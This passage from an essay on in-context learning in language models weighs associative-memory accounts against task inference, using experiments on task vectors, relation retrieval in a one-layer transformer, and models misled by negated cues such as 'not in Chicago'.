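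The full theory has two more parts. Open gates suppress the gates of similar memories, and retrieval feeds back into the gates, so that a memory that is winning opens its own gate further. When the system settles, the vector of scores is

$$
r=s+\lambda A^{-1}u+\lambda^2A^{-1}p
$$

The vector $s$ contains the matches with the query, $u$ contains the context's input to each gate, $p$ contains the retrieval probabilities, and the matrix $A$ describes how the gates suppress one another. If suppression is strong enough, one gate dominates even when the context favors none of them. Suppression suits the example badly because capital cities presumably have similar representations, so their gates would suppress one another when the context should hold them all open.

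In the simulations, giving the context more influence made retrieval more resistant to noise in the query. However, the simulated context was a noisy copy of the target memory, so the simulations don't test whether knowing only the category is enough to retrieve it.

The experiments on Llama-3-8B come closer to doing so. Choraria and colleagues treated the output vectors of the model's vocabulary as the stored memories. For each query, they recorded the residual stream with and without demonstrations. They used the average difference across queries as the context and the state without demonstrations as the query. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled by sentiment, adding the context to the query achieved at most about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for ordinary in-context learning.

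This result is impressive for a sum of two vectors, but it supports less of the theory than it appears to, because the tested formula leaves out both the suppression and the feedback. The formula only adds a task vector and then applies a readout, which anyone who believed in task vectors would also have tried. The 86% is the best result from a sweep over layers for the context, layers for the query and values of $\lambda$, and Choraria and colleagues don't describe using a separate set of reviews to choose the combination. Accuracy was much lower on datasets with four and six labels, though ordinary in-context learning also did worse on them.

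Having only two labels creates a more basic problem. The formula prefers "positive" to "negative" when

$$
(m_{\text{pos}}-m_{\text{neg}})\cdot x+\lambda\,(m_{\text{pos}}-m_{\text{neg}})\cdot c>0
$$

where $c$ is the averaged context. The second term is the same for every review. The context can therefore raise both labels above the rest of the vocabulary and move the dividing line between them, but it can't change which of two reviews looks more positive. All of that information has to be in the state without demonstrations. The 86% is thus good evidence that Llama already represents sentiment before it sees any examples, which is recall from the weights in a fairly pure form.

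For the same reason, the formula can't explain how a model follows exchanged labels. If happy reviews score higher for "positive" without demonstrations, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change that. The formula doesn't explain "foo" and "bar" well either, because nothing in a state without demonstrations links complaints with "bar". Some of the missing nine points on SST-2 may come from labels that the full model looks up in the prompt, from the omitted terms, or from later layers that combine the query and the context in other ways.

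Two further experiments are only suggestive. With demonstrations, the candidate words in the later layers were reduced to roughly the set of labels, which fits the idea of narrowing. But any model that answers confidently will end up with few candidates. On factual questions, a context from correct demonstrations strengthened the right answer, and one from wrong demonstrations strengthened its competitors. Those queries had the form "the capital of France is", so they already included the relation that the context was supposed to supply.

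### Retrieving the relation

In the prompt about capitals, the type of answer is enough to identify the task. The same is true of an example in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), where the model has to infer from the demonstrations whether to give a landmark's country or its year of construction. Narrowing the answers to years would be enough to select the year of construction, but this wouldn't work if two relations had the same possible answers.

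*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies that harder case with a one-layer transformer. In the paper's example, Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston, and Bob was born in Chicago and worked in San Francisco. The prompt pairs Jack with Boston and Alice with New York, then gives Bob. The answer is Chicago rather than San Francisco only because the demonstrations pair people with their birthplaces.

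The feed-forward layer stores each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and answer, and any two parts retrieve the third. The model uses this memory twice, both times for pattern completion. It first infers the task by retrieving the relation "was born in" from the demonstrated pairs, then combines that relation with Bob to retrieve Chicago.

The first step has a catch. If attention simply averages the four demonstrated words, the memory receives the same mixture for "Jack, Boston, Alice, New York" as for "Jack, New York, Alice, Boston", so birthplace and workplace get equal support. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the attention to Jack and Boston, and $a_3$ and $a_4$ the attention to Alice and New York. The lead of the right relation is then proportional to

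$$
(a_1-a_3)(a_2-a_4)
$$

Equal attention makes this zero, so the model has to favor one pair, for example by giving attention of 0.3 to each word of the first pair and 0.2 to each word of the second. Huang and colleagues prove that training leads to this unequal attention, and in their experiments as few as eight training sequences were often enough. Blending memories is harmful here because the blend doesn't preserve which answer went with which subject.

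Unlike a pretrained model, Huang and colleagues' model was trained to output the relation before the answer, with the correct relation supplied for each training example. Without this supervision, the model they analyze can't exceed one-third accuracy. In most experiments, they also built the memory by hand, although the same attention pattern appeared when the model learned its memory in training.

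### Can recall and task inference be told apart?

If recall from the weights includes recalling the relation, then for prompts like these it is the same account as task inference, and no pattern of right and wrong answers will distinguish them. The regression models with a finite list of tasks led to the same conclusion.

In a narrower form of recall, the context only adds a fixed bonus to each possible answer, as in the formula that Choraria and colleagues tested. This does lead to a different prediction, because two relations with the same set of answers would get nearly the same bonuses. An experimenter could test this by taking one vector from demonstrations of birthplaces and another from demonstrations of workplaces, using cities that are equally common in both roles, and inserting each into prompts that contain only a name. The two vectors should lead to the same city for most people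 if the bonuses are fixed, whereas the answers should switch between birthplace and workplace if each vector represents its relation.

Hendel and colleagues' results include something close to this test. Two of their tasks ask for the first or the last letter of a short list, so the possible answers are the same. Without demonstrations, LLaMA 13B gave the first letter 77% of the time and the last letter 7% of the time. With the vector for "last", it gave the last letter 70% of the time. A fixed bonus for each letter of the alphabet could not produce that change for lists in general. In these tasks the answer appears in the query, but a similar pair, which asks for the next or the previous letter, relies on knowledge of the alphabet. Vectors raised accuracy from 31% to 100% for the next letter and from 5% to 34% for the previous one. The gain for the previous letter is modest, but ordinary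 demonstrations reached only 50% on that task. The fixed-bonus version therefore fails as a general account, and the context must be able to select a relation.

A second test uses words that are associated with a wrong answer but are not evidence for it. An associative memory should respond to these words, but a system that had correctly inferred the task should not. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, ran this test on GPT-2, Gemma and Llama 2. All the models placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but after a sentence stating that the tower is not in Chicago, GPT-2 and a small Gemma model placed it in Chicago. Llama 2 did so when the sentence appeared several times in a row.

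Jiang and colleagues then used a large collection of facts, each with a true and a false answer, and put "Do not think of" and the false answer before each question. This made the false answer more probable than the true one much more often, and repeating the instruction strengthened the effect. They explain this effect with a one-layer model that averages the words in the context and passes the result through an outer-product memory, which links each answer to the words that usually accompany it. "Capital" and "France" both make Paris more likely, while "Chicago" favours a different answer even when "not" comes before it.

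Much of this effect could be lookup in the context, since the model can copy the false answer from the prompt. Jiang and colleagues report that related words can also mislead the models, such as "France" when the false answer is "French", which is better evidence that the context cues memories in the weights. The models are also old and fairly weak, and the instruction-tuned Gemma already needed a more elaborate prompt before it gave the wrong city.

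A cleaner version would keep the demonstrations of capitals, leaving out Tokyo, and add a sentence about sushi before "France ->". The sentence would have no bearing on the task and wouldn't name Tokyo either, so a rise in the probability of "Tokyo" couldn't come from copying from the prompt. But text that mentions sushi is more likely to mention Tokyo, so a small rise would fit both views. Only a rise that brought "Tokyo" close to the probability of "Paris" would clearly favor association over inference.
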